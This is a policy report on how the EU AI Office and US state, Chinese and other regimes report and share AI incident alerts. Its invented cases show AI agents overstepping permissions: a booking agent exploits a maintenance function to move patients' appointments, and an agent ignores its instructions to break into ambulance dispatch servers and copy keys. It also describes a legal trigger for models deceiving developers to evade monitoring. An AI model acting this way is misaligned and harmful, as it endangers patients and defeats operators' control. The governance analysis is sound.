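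Several recent proposals call for something similar. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends common protocols for sharing incident data, with controls on who can see what. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says organisations should be able to act on urgent alerts without learning proprietary details of a model. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts to examine what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. They distinguish the evidence a company must log to reconstruct an incident from the part it should disclose, but don't settle how much that part should include. This is easier to decide for an alert than for a report, because the reader in Santiago doesn't have to reconstruct the incident.

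### Sorting the nine items

For each of the nine items the Code requires, the Office can ask what a recipient could do with it and what an attacker or competitor could do with it if it leaked. The answers put the items in roughly this order.

| Item in the report | Governments that may receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Any | Officials can search their own records for the same days |
| Harm and victims | Any, in general terms | They need to know what is at stake, but not who was hurt |
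| Model | Any | Without it, nobody can look for the affected products |
| Provider's response | Any, for steps already taken | It shows whether the danger continues; future plans could tell an attacker how much time is left |
| Recommendation to authorities | Any | This is the part they act on |
| Chain of events | Those with a confidentiality arrangement | Specialists can recognise the same sequence, but so can an imitator |
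| Material showing the model's part | Those with an arrangement, as a description | They can judge how good the evidence is without reading the logs |
| Patterns and near misses | Those with an arrangement | They can compare their own cases; the data may expose other customers |
| Root cause | None until a fix exists, then those with an arrangement | The inputs and the failed safeguards amount to instructions for an attack |

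Most governments lose little if the alert omits the root cause, since only the provider can change the model. The omission matters more to an AI safety institute that wants to test whether other companies' models fail in the same way. If that test can't wait for the fix, the Office could make an exception and share the root cause with one named laboratory.

The Office should write the alert from scratch instead of redacting the report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone can hide protected information in a long report, and that an attacker might even cause an incident to force a rival's secrets into one. They prefer fixed categories to free text, as long as each category covers enough cases. Categories that are harmless separately can still identify a victim in combination, as "hospital, scheduling software, Peru, March" probably would.

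### Who decides, and how fast

EU cybersecurity law already has a workable rule for sharing alerts. Under *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), part of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer notifies a national cybersecurity team when attackers are exploiting a security flaw in its product. The team must pass the notification on "without delay" to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is sold. If the team wants to wait, it must immediately tell the EU's cybersecurity agency why and until when.

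The AI Office could adopt the same default for governments outside the Union. One official on duty would decide, and anyone who wanted to hold an alert back would have to write down a reason and an end date.

Published proposals on speed concern how quickly companies should report to governments. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a March 2025 proposal, notes that American nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours to notify their regulator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents and 15 days for the mildest. A company that follows the Code may already have taken two to fifteen days to report, so the Office shouldn't add more than one day.

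The provider should see the draft because it is the most likely to spot a mistake. It might have four hours to correct facts and point out secrets, and the official would then decide. Similarly, under Article 16 a manufacturer can ask for a delay but can't impose one. Better still, the Office could ask providers to attach a paragraph to each report and let the Office send that paragraph abroad. Companies in EU competition cases routinely supply non-confidential versions of their documents. The paragraph would very likely be bland, but the official would have the full report and could ask for more detail.

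### Naming the model

The model's name alone is of limited use. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*, a system for reporting flaws in AI products. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but most of the systems collect only the model's name. A hospital administrator may know the name of the booking assistant but not which model it uses. The alert should therefore also name the finished product, if the Office knows it and the name doesn't point to an unfixed weakness.

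Naming one model can also mislead. Some flaws affect many companies' models at once, and a hospital that uses a competitor's model might conclude that its model is safe. The alert should say whether anyone has checked other models. The Office could also send it to the other providers. The Code of Practice drafted by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to take account of information from the AI Office when they identify risks, so an alert would oblige them to consider whether their own models have the flaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise says that one reason to collect incident reports is to help regulators and industry coordinate on fixes.

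The one good reason to leave out the model's name is that attackers could learn from it which model to use. This matters only until the provider has blocked the dangerous use. During those hours or days, the Office could give the name only to governments with an arrangement.

### Rules for recipients

Cybersecurity teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share them. FIRST, an international forum of such teams, publishes the standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which defines the labels as follows.

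| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the same organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A national team's "clients" include the organisations it serves, so a Canadian team could send an AMBER alert to Canada's hospitals. If the sender of a GREEN alert doesn't define the "community", recipients should assume it means cybersecurity specialists. That would leave out most hospital managers, so the sender of an AI alert has to specify who belongs to the community.

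The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the labels aren't legally binding, don't replace a confidentiality arrangement and don't override freedom-of-information laws. A text that goes to some 170 governments should therefore contain nothing that would do harm if published, whatever its label. CISA also advises listeners to treat anything a speaker doesn't label as CLEAR. Under that convention, an official who telephones a foreign colleague and forgets to give a label has allowed the colleague to share the information with anyone.

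ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, uses a second set of colours, the Permissible Actions Protocol, to limit what recipients do with information, because an administrator who probes an attacker's server, for example, may reveal that somebody is watching. In an AI alert, one plain sentence would usually be enough to state such limits, for example a request not to reproduce the fault on a live system.

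### Corrections

A first alert will contain mistakes, so recipients need to know which parts are firm. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose that companies mark each entry in a report as known, estimated or unknown, and that a reference number link the first report to every later one. Both ideas suit alerts equally well.

A correction must go to everyone who received the original alert, under the same number, and recipients must forward it to everyone they told. If the Office withdraws an alert, it should say so in the first line, so that a ministry that has told 80 hospitals to switch something off sees the withdrawal immediately.

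### When to say less, or nothing

A warning can do harm if it reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when a national cybersecurity team may delay passing on a notification because of what it contains. Sharing must create more risk than it removes, even with a label such as AMBER, and at least one of these conditions must hold:

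- the manufacturer expects to have a fix or guidance for users within 72 hours;
- the notification alone would be enough to build an attack;
- the team can share enough for others to protect themselves, and hold back the rest;
- the team is mediating between the manufacturer and the researchers who found the flaw.

If a fix promised within 72 hours doesn't arrive, the team must share the notification. A team may also withhold the notification from one recipient that can't keep it confidential, for instance because intruders are in its network, while informing the others.

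The third condition is the most useful one for the AI Office, because foreign authorities can often protect people without knowing what the weakness is. For example, they can disconnect an agent after learning only that it has broken into a system like theirs. Withholding an alert entirely makes sense only if every useful precaution would reveal the weakness and a fix is close. Even then, the delay needs a firm end date, because some flaws in AI models are never completely fixed. People keep finding new ways around models' safeguards, so waiting for a complete fix would mean never sending the alert.

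### An invented case: the hospital bookings

The following incident is invented. A Spanish firm sells an AI agent that books medical appointments for insurance customers, and the agent runs on a Californian company's systemic-risk model, Model X. In March 2027, an insurer in Peru asks the agent to find earlier appointments for some patients. The agent logs in to a hospital group's scheduling system with the insurer's account. It then finds a maintenance function that the supplier of the scheduling software, Y, forgot to close, and uses that function to move other patients out of earlier slots.

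The Californian company learns of its model's part on Monday 8 March. It might argue that harm in Peru falls outside the Act, but it treats the case as a serious cybersecurity breach, due by Saturday, and reports on Thursday. In outline, the report reads:

1. Dates: 2 to 5 March; the start is an estimate.
2. Harm: 340 appointments moved at nine hospitals in Peru. One patient, whose heart operation the agent postponed, is in intensive care.
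3. Chain of events: login with the insurer's account, discovery of the maintenance function, wider access, changed appointments.
4. Model: Model X, version 2, through the company's programming interface.
5. Material: records of 61 requests; the Spanish firm has the rest.
6. Response: the company has suspended the agent and told the supplier of Y, which expects a fix on 22 March.
7. Recommendation: block automated logins to Y until then.
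8. Root cause: incomplete. The report includes the inputs that make the model repeat the behaviour.
9. Patterns: two earlier attempts by the same agent on other booking systems, both unsuccessful.

The Office calls the Peruvian health ministry first. The hospital group already knows that somebody moved its appointments, and the ministry can have staff phone the affected patients that afternoon. The Office doesn't need to hand over the company's logs to tell the ministry how the agent got in.

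Suppose that Canada and a few other governments have signed confidentiality arrangements by then. On Friday they receive this:

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. You may also share this alert with your health ministry and national cybersecurity team. This is version 1 of Alert 4, dated 12 March, and we will update it by 16 March. We know that between about 2 and 5 March, an AI agent for medical bookings moved 340 appointments at a hospital group in Peru. The agent used Model X, version 2. It logged in to scheduling software Y with an insurer's valid account, then gained access that the account should not have had. The provider has suspended the agent. Two earlier attempts on other systems failed. We estimate that the supplier will fix Y by 22 March. We do not know whether other agents or models can do the same. Please block automated logins to Y, keep access records from 1 February onwards, and look for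 accounts that moved many appointments within minutes. Do not try to reproduce the fault on a live system.

The statement that the agent used a valid account is probably the most valuable, because a Canadian hospital that searched only for failed passwords would find nothing. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to record whose identity an agent used for each action, because this helps distinguish badly managed permissions from a break-in.

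The Canadian team can find out which hospitals use Y and tell them to block automated logins. It doesn't have to show them the alert, since CISA's guidance allows recipients to use restricted information to protect others without sharing the document. Canada's AI safety institute can begin testing whether other models also look for a way around a booking account's permissions.

All other governments, including Chile's, receive a shorter text:

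> This TLP:GREEN alert (Alert 4, version 1, 12 March) is for health authorities, cybersecurity teams, hospitals and their software suppliers. The next update is due by 16 March. In early March, an AI agent using Model X, version 2, moved patients' appointments at a South American hospital group without permission. The provider has suspended the agent. We do not know whether other agents, or other models, can do the same. Please ask hospitals to keep access records from 1 February onwards, to confirm by telephone any urgent appointment that an automated account has moved, and to report similar cases to your national contact.

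The Chilean ministry can forward this to its hospitals within the hour, but it can't tell them which software is at risk, because naming Y ten days before the fix would show attackers where to look. The Office can partly make up for this by asking the supplier to warn its customers, since the supplier knows which Chilean hospitals use Y. On 22 March, once the fix is out, a later version of the alert, labelled CLEAR, names Y and includes a request that everyone install the fix.

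### False alarms and late warnings

On that Friday, the Office doesn't know whether the agent's behaviour is a general danger or the result of one hospital group's settings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 hospitals in the partner countries use Y, and that blocking automated logins costs them €1 million in staff time over the ten days until the fix. If the danger is general, four of these hospitals will have a similar incident, each costing €1 million, and the incidents will be spread evenly over the ten days. The Office will know by the fifth day whether the danger is general.

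| What the Office does | If the danger is general | If it was only Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Warns at once and never withdraws the alert | Saves €3 million | Costs €1 million |
| Warns at once and withdraws the alert on day 5 if it was wrong | Saves €3 million | Costs €0.5 million |
| Waits until day 5 and warns only if the danger is general | Saves €1.5 million | Costs nothing |

If the Office never withdrew its alerts, warning at once would be better than waiting only when the danger was more than 40% likely to be general. If it withdraws a mistaken alert on the fifth day, the threshold falls to 25%. The Office can therefore reasonably warn on weaker evidence if it reliably corrects its mistakes. These figures don't include the patients' suffering, and counting it would lower both thresholds.

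These costs are also why the general alert requests so little. If it requested that 10,000 hospitals stop automated bookings, at the same cost per hospital, this would cost €50 million and would have to prevent more than 50 incidents to be worthwhile. Keeping records costs almost nothing. An early alert based on thin evidence should include cheap precautions, and the expensive ones can wait for a later version.

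Early alerts also bring in evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A nurse in Valparaíso who reads that an AI agent has been moving appointments may recognise the same problem in what looked like a clerical error last week.

Alert fatigue, the usual objection, is unlikely if the Office sends only a handful of alerts a year. Sidhu and colleagues describe it among staff who watch automated monitoring systems, where alarms arrive in large numbers and people stop reading them if too many turn out to be wrong. A single notorious mistake could still drive away the Office's readers and some of the accused company's customers. Careful wording reduces both risks, and so would an annual count of the alerts the Office sent and withdrew. A ministry in Santiago that knew nine of the last ten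 alerts had been right would have a good reason to open the next one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already includes published official records of how authorities handled specific incidents among its criteria for assessing incident reporting.

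## Whether separate reporting regimes fragment global alerting

The alert about the Peruvian hospitals begins with a Californian company's report to Brussels. The company may also have to report to California, which has required such reports since January 2026, and to New York and Illinois, which will require them from 1 January 2027. China, South Korea and Japan have their own rules. Legislators wrote all of these separately, and it isn't obvious whether that makes a foreign government more or less likely to get a warning.

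### The American state laws

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations normally falls under the EU duty but not the Californian one. Four kinds of event count:

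1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
3. loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

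A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The burst pumps in Portugal would almost certainly not qualify. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the test. The fourth kind of event is the closest fit because it requires no injury, but a prosecutor would have to show that agents sharing tips on a German wiki had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

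If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as "any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". This notice goes to a different recipient from the ordinary filing, though summaries tend to list it as a faster version of the same one. The wording doesn't limit the notice to American agencies, so if the people in danger are in Santiago, the agency with jurisdiction is arguably Chilean. California's legislators were probably thinking of the local police, and the words "as required by law" may narrow the duty further. Still, New York and Illinois copied this clause, and it is the only one in the three laws that might require a company to warn a foreign government directly.

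The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of event but allows only 72 hours to report them. That period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also gives the company 72 hours, and requires it to tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

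All three states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws, but they differ on who else may receive them. California and Illinois list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Neither law expressly forbids sending a report abroad, but a list of permitted recipients usually implies that others are excluded. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, taking into account the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. On an ordinary reading, that phrase covers both the AI Office and a Chilean ministry. New York's office may therefore be freer than the AI Office to warn Chile, because it doesn't need a confidentiality arrangement first.

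### Washington and Asia

The United States still has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 because the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), reports would go to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers would have seven days to report, and each further day without a report would be a separate offence, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

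A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a better trigger. It uses California's four kinds of event but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The deadline would be 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier House draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

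Neither bill is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

China's rules are mainly about content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. A second set of rules, on synthetic images, sound and text, requires "timely" reports to the national internet regulator. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting system isn't directly tied to catastrophic events. The 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model in testing.

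China's cybersecurity rules set much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a larger incident to the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. But this duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, and they may not know that an AI agent was involved.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems that pass a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations must set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents and submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. These duties do not include reporting each incident. Japan's 2025 AI law has no reporting duty or penalties. The government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and expects companies to cooperate.

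| Regime | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Secrecy | Power to share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Four kinds of harm; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Article 78 | Yes, with regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to another authority if life is in danger | Exempt from public records law | Not mentioned; the list of recipients is domestic |
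| New York, from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As California | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Exempt from public records law | Arguably yes, to "other governmental entities" |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As California | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Exempt from public records law | Not mentioned; the list of recipients is domestic |
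| US federal law | None | None | None | None | None |
| China | Internet regulator and other authorities | Illegal content or misuse; larger network incidents | "Promptly"; 1 to 4 hours for most network incidents | Officials must protect state and trade secrets | No specific power |
| South Korea | Science ministry | No duty for single incidents | None | No rule for AI incidents | General cooperation through its AI safety institute |
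| Japan | None | None | None | None | General cooperation only |

### An intrusion on 1 March 2027

Suppose a Chilean firm runs ambulance dispatch software for cities in Chile, Peru and Portugal. A customer of the Californian company is using an AI agent to look for faults in the customer's own systems. The agent ignores its instructions, breaks into the Chilean firm's servers, copies the login keys and leaves. The Californian company, which has signed the Code, discovers the breach at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. Its model is on sale in the EU and is large enough to fall under all three state laws.

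In the first version of the case, nobody is hurt. In the second, the intrusion also shuts down dispatch in one Chilean city for an hour. A patient waiting for an ambulance suffers a lasting injury, and the system is still unstable.

| Who hears from the company | Nobody hurt | One patient injured, others in danger |
|---|---|---|
| A police or safety agency with jurisdiction | Nothing due | Tuesday 2 March, 9 am |
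| New York's office | Probably nothing due | Thursday 4 March, 9 am |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Probably nothing due | Thursday 4 March, 9 am |
| AI Office | Saturday 6 March | Saturday 6 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably nothing due | Tuesday 16 March |
| Chinese, South Korean and Japanese authorities | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Chilean and Peruvian governments | Nothing due | Nothing due, unless a Chilean agency counts as the one with jurisdiction |

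In the first version, only the AI Office receives a report, and the company could argue that even this report is voluntary, because a breach counts as a serious incident under guidelines, not under the Act. The Office has no obligation to tell authorities in Portugal, where ambulances use the same software. Authorities in California, where the company has its headquarters, may never learn of the breach.

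A 2024 Chilean law requires operators of essential services to report significant attacks to the national cybersecurity agency within three hours of learning of them, a far shorter deadline than any in the AI laws. But in the first version the agent left quietly, so the operators would not know to report it. The keys could still open the dispatch systems of three countries, and only the company and, from Saturday, the AI Office would know.

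With the injury in the second version, five American recipients receive notice if the company treats a US agency as the one with jurisdiction. The injury changes almost nothing for the South Americans. Peru, whose ambulances could be affected next, still has no right to notice from any of those recipients.

### How separate regimes can weaken a warning

Differing definitions are the most serious problem. Signatories of the Code treat the theft of a model's weights as a serious breach, but under the state laws it counts only if somebody is hurt. If the AI Office told a California official about a theft that hurt nobody, the official might reasonably reply that no critical safety incident had occurred. Authorities that use different terms for the same event will also have trouble comparing their records.

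Duplicate filings take time when the company has the least to spare. In the second version of the case, the company has four deadlines in the first five days, and the people who understand the failure also have to stop it. The law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the New York law "another unique state standard". The three state laws also describe their duties as cumulative, so filing in New York doesn't excuse the company from filing in California.

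None of the laws gives an incident a number that the other authorities would recognise, which will also make the public record hard to interpret. Each state must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If each report lists four incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether there were four incidents in total, twelve, or some number in between.

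Most countries have no authority legally designated to receive AI incident reports, so a company that wants to warn them has to guess where to send the warning, as OpenAI did in Australia. The United States has much the same problem at the national level. In December 2025, The Future Society was calling for a federal incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

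Models that are never sold in the EU create a different gap. If a Chinese company sold a powerful model in Chile and Peru but not in the EU, the AI Office would have no right to an incident report. California's definition of a developer has no geographical limit, but the state would find it hard to collect a fine from a company in China. Only China's authorities would probably hear about an incident, perhaps quickly. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a 24-hour protocol and named contacts for reaching government agencies. Chinese rules don't require those agencies to share what they learn with other countries.

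A Chinese company that sells in Europe may face conflicting duties. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine AI companies, so a cautious company might treat the Office as a law enforcement body and seek approval before reporting. No AI case seems to have tested this, but a five-day reporting deadline would leave little time to get approval.

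### Why several regimes may do little harm

The EU has avoided the worst fragmentation within its own borders by creating the AI Office. Without it, a provider might have had to report the same model failure to 27 national authorities in two dozen languages. Officials outside the EU, such as in Canada, can now also contact a single office to find out whether a model is failing in Europe.

Sending a report to several authorities can also reduce the chance that it is missed. If the AI Office leaves a report unread over a weekend, an official in New York or Illinois may read it. If three authorities each overlooked the importance of a report one time in five, and their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook the same report in only 0.8% of cases.

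The California, New York and Illinois laws share their most important element, the definition of a reportable incident. An incident that falls outside the definition in one state falls outside it in all three, so the additional laws offer no more protection against that gap. The European definition helped in 2026 because it was different. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, while California's law, then the only one of the three in force, probably didn't require a report.

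The overlap is more useful for models in testing. The EU duty depends partly on whether a model has reached the market, but California's applies once a company has begun training a large enough model. California's reporting form includes an item on whether the incident involved internal use. If a model shelved before release injured someone, California could clearly require a report, but it is doubtful that the AI Office could.

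All three states will also accept reports from the public, and their laws don't require the sender to live there. A Chilean ambulance firm that suspected an American model was at fault could therefore write to the state office in Sacramento, provided it knew the office existed and could identify the developer. Officials may read such a report but aren't required to.

Few companies have to file, so the burden on industry is easy to exaggerate. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and their developers can afford the extra legal costs. This argument will weaken with time, since the firm cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

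Jurisdictions also copy early rules, which brings regimes closer together without a treaty. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, and the final version shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois then adopted a virtually identical definition.

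But Illinois also copied two of California's mistakes, a list of permitted recipients that leaves out foreign governments and a requirement that somebody be hurt. If Australia or Chile uses California's law as a model, its officials will be unable to demand reports on incidents like most of those in 2026. Copying helps alerting only if the copied law is good, and on this point the FRONTIER bill would be a better model.

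### What happened in cybersecurity and finance

Governments have required reports of computer attacks for much longer than reports of AI incidents, so cybersecurity shows what AI reporting might look like after twenty years of separate laws. In September 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. Banks, hospitals and pipeline operators each had different forms, triggers and deadlines.

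This is strong evidence that reporting rules multiply when nobody coordinates them. Consolidating them is also slow. A 2022 law required CISA to write a single rule for critical infrastructure, and the agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. But CISA expected its rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations. The AI laws cover a few dozen at most, and a group that small could more easily agree on a common form.

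The department's count also measures paperwork and doesn't measure how many warnings arrived late because of it. The May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which cut off fuel to much of the American east coast, is more helpful here. The company called the FBI, which told CISA. CISA's acting director later told senators that the company probably wouldn't have contacted the agency otherwise. One report was enough because the FBI passed it on. Under the AI laws, reports go to several different first recipients, which have hardly any duty to tell anyone else.

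Fragmentation is more dangerous when governments compete to be told first, as a Chinese case shows. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used on a large share of the world's servers. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which is standard practice in security. China's industry ministry then suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. The suspension gives Chinese engineers a reason to delay reporting such flaws abroad.

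The EU and the US have tried to align their rules for reporting cyber incidents. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security and the European Commission's digital department, which houses the AI Office, published a comparison of the two systems on six aspects, including definitions, deadlines, the contents of reports and public disclosure. The deadlines were fairly compatible. EU law requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, while Homeland Security had recommended 72 hours for the first report. A company that met the EU deadlines would therefore also meet the American one.

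The comparison was useful but didn't produce an agreement, and a company with a breach on both continents still has to file reports on both. However, officials who can read each other's forms are better placed to exchange warnings, which is what would matter to Chile.

Finance has made more progress towards common reporting. The Financial Stability Board found in 2021 that banks were reporting the same cyber incident to authorities in several countries, which wanted different information at different times. In April 2025 it published a common format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). FIRE defines the items of information in a report and how to record them, so that a computer can read a report from any country. Adoption is voluntary, some items are optional, and each authority keeps its own reporting triggers and deadlines.

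The board took about four years to go from diagnosing the problem to finishing the format, and AI has no equivalent body. The format also doesn't address what counts as an incident or who may tell whom about one, the two problems that do the most damage in AI incident reporting.

This evidence supports the complaint about duplicate paperwork but gives less support to the claim that duplication stops warnings. The authorities in the Colonial case coped with a messy system because they were allowed to talk to each other and did so. Three more state reporting laws would not harm Chile, and might help it, if one of the agencies receiving the reports were instructed to notify the Chilean government.

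### A common form

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, covering matters such as the type and severity of harm. The framework suits a public database well, but an authority that received a confidential report could also use the categories to describe the incident to a counterpart abroad without revealing who was involved.

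A common reporting form would be easy to write. The three states ask for four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Code's nine items cover the date and the description, so a form with eleven items would satisfy all four regimes. A company could leave the harder items blank until it had the answers. Filing the form once, by New York's 72-hour deadline, would also meet every deadline in the Code except the one for critical infrastructure.

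The form should also have fields for a case number and a list of the other authorities that have received the report. The company could assign the number, so no government would have to defer to another. An official in Illinois who saw that the AI Office had the same report would know whom to call, and the researcher in Santiago could count the incident only once if the annual reports included the numbers.

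Cybersecurity specialists have used shared numbers to identify software flaws since 1999 and rely heavily on them. But one US government contract pays for most of that system, and in April 2025 the government came within hours of letting it expire. If companies assigned the numbers themselves, the numbering would not depend on outside funding.

A shared form doesn't change what each authority may legally do with the contents. If the AI Office and California both hold the same case, each still needs legal permission to discuss its confidential parts. Companies may also object that a single text has to meet the strictest standard everywhere, and that their lawyers would want to write differently for an office that can fine them 3% of turnover than for one whose state can seek $1 million. That is a real drawback, but officials have trouble telling what happened precisely because versions differ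 for legal reasons.

### Accepting another regime's filing

Under mutual recognition, an authority treats a report sent to another government as if the company had sent it to the authority directly. The state laws already contain a limited version of this. California may designate a federal law whose reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and a company that follows the federal rules then complies with the state's. New York has a similar clause. The equivalent section in Illinois, titled "Interoperability", also requires the federal law to include independent audits, so a law that dealt only with incident reports wouldn't qualify.

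Perhaps no state will accept a report to the AI Office in this way, but at least one American legislator was prepared to rely on European rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would have treated a developer as meeting certain safety and transparency requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's. As introduced that February, the bill was about shielding developers from liability, and many people would dislike it for that reason.

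Accepting a report filed with another regulator can weaken alerting. If California accepted a company's report to the EU and received nothing itself, the company would save an afternoon's work, but one fewer government would know about the danger. New York's law avoids this by requiring a company that relies on federal rules to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. The FRONTIER bill would also help keep states informed, by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports from the federal government.

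CISA's 2022 law contains the most useful model for an agreement between governments. A company needn't report to CISA if it has given substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. An AI agreement between the Union and an American authority could set the same condition. The company would file once, and the authority that accepted the report would have to promise to pass it on to the other.

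Sharing incident reports with Brussels would work best under a federal law, because one federal recipient would be easier to deal with than three state ones and better able to sign a confidentiality arrangement. The FRONTIER bill's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But if Congress overrode the state laws, New York would lose its broad power to share reports. The federal text should therefore include the same power, to help warnings reach other countries.

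Until then, the Office could deal with the states. Californian agencies do sign cooperation agreements with foreign regulators, as the state's privacy agency did with its French counterpart in 2024. It is less clear whether a state body counts as a regulatory authority of a "third country" under Article 78(5), although California's emergency office is in a third country and has a role in enforcing the law.

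The Union would also have to change its own rules, because Article 55 requires a report to the AI Office and has no exception for one sent elsewhere. This matters little if the common form exists, because adding the AI Office to the list of recipients takes the company almost no extra work.

### Which authority leads

When several authorities hold the same report, each may assume another will act, or they may all question the company at once. Aviation rules address this problem by normally having the country where an aircraft crashes lead the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send their own experts.

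That rule fits AI badly. In the ambulance case, it would put Chile in charge, which has the damaged servers but no power over the company and no means of testing the model. The natural alternative is the developer's home country, but American federal officials currently have no right to a report. For models on sale in the Union, this leaves the AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Inviting American experts to take part, as in aviation, would be useful and might ease any American objection to Brussels leading an inquiry into a Californian company.

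The EU's data protection law shows the risk of giving a lead authority too much control. The regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads on cross-border cases, and for many of the largest American technology companies that country is Ireland. Regulators in other member states complained for years that Irish cases moved too slowly, but they could do little until the Irish regulator had produced a draft decision.

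A lead authority for AI incidents should therefore be in charge of questioning the company and testing the model, but should not be able to veto warnings. The first authority with enough information to issue an alert would send it with the shared case number, and the lead would issue the corrections. In the second version of the ambulance case, New York could warn Chile, Peru and Portugal on Thursday morning instead of waiting for a report to reach Brussels on Saturday. The two alerts might disagree at first, but a dispatcher in Lima who received both would still know to change the keys.
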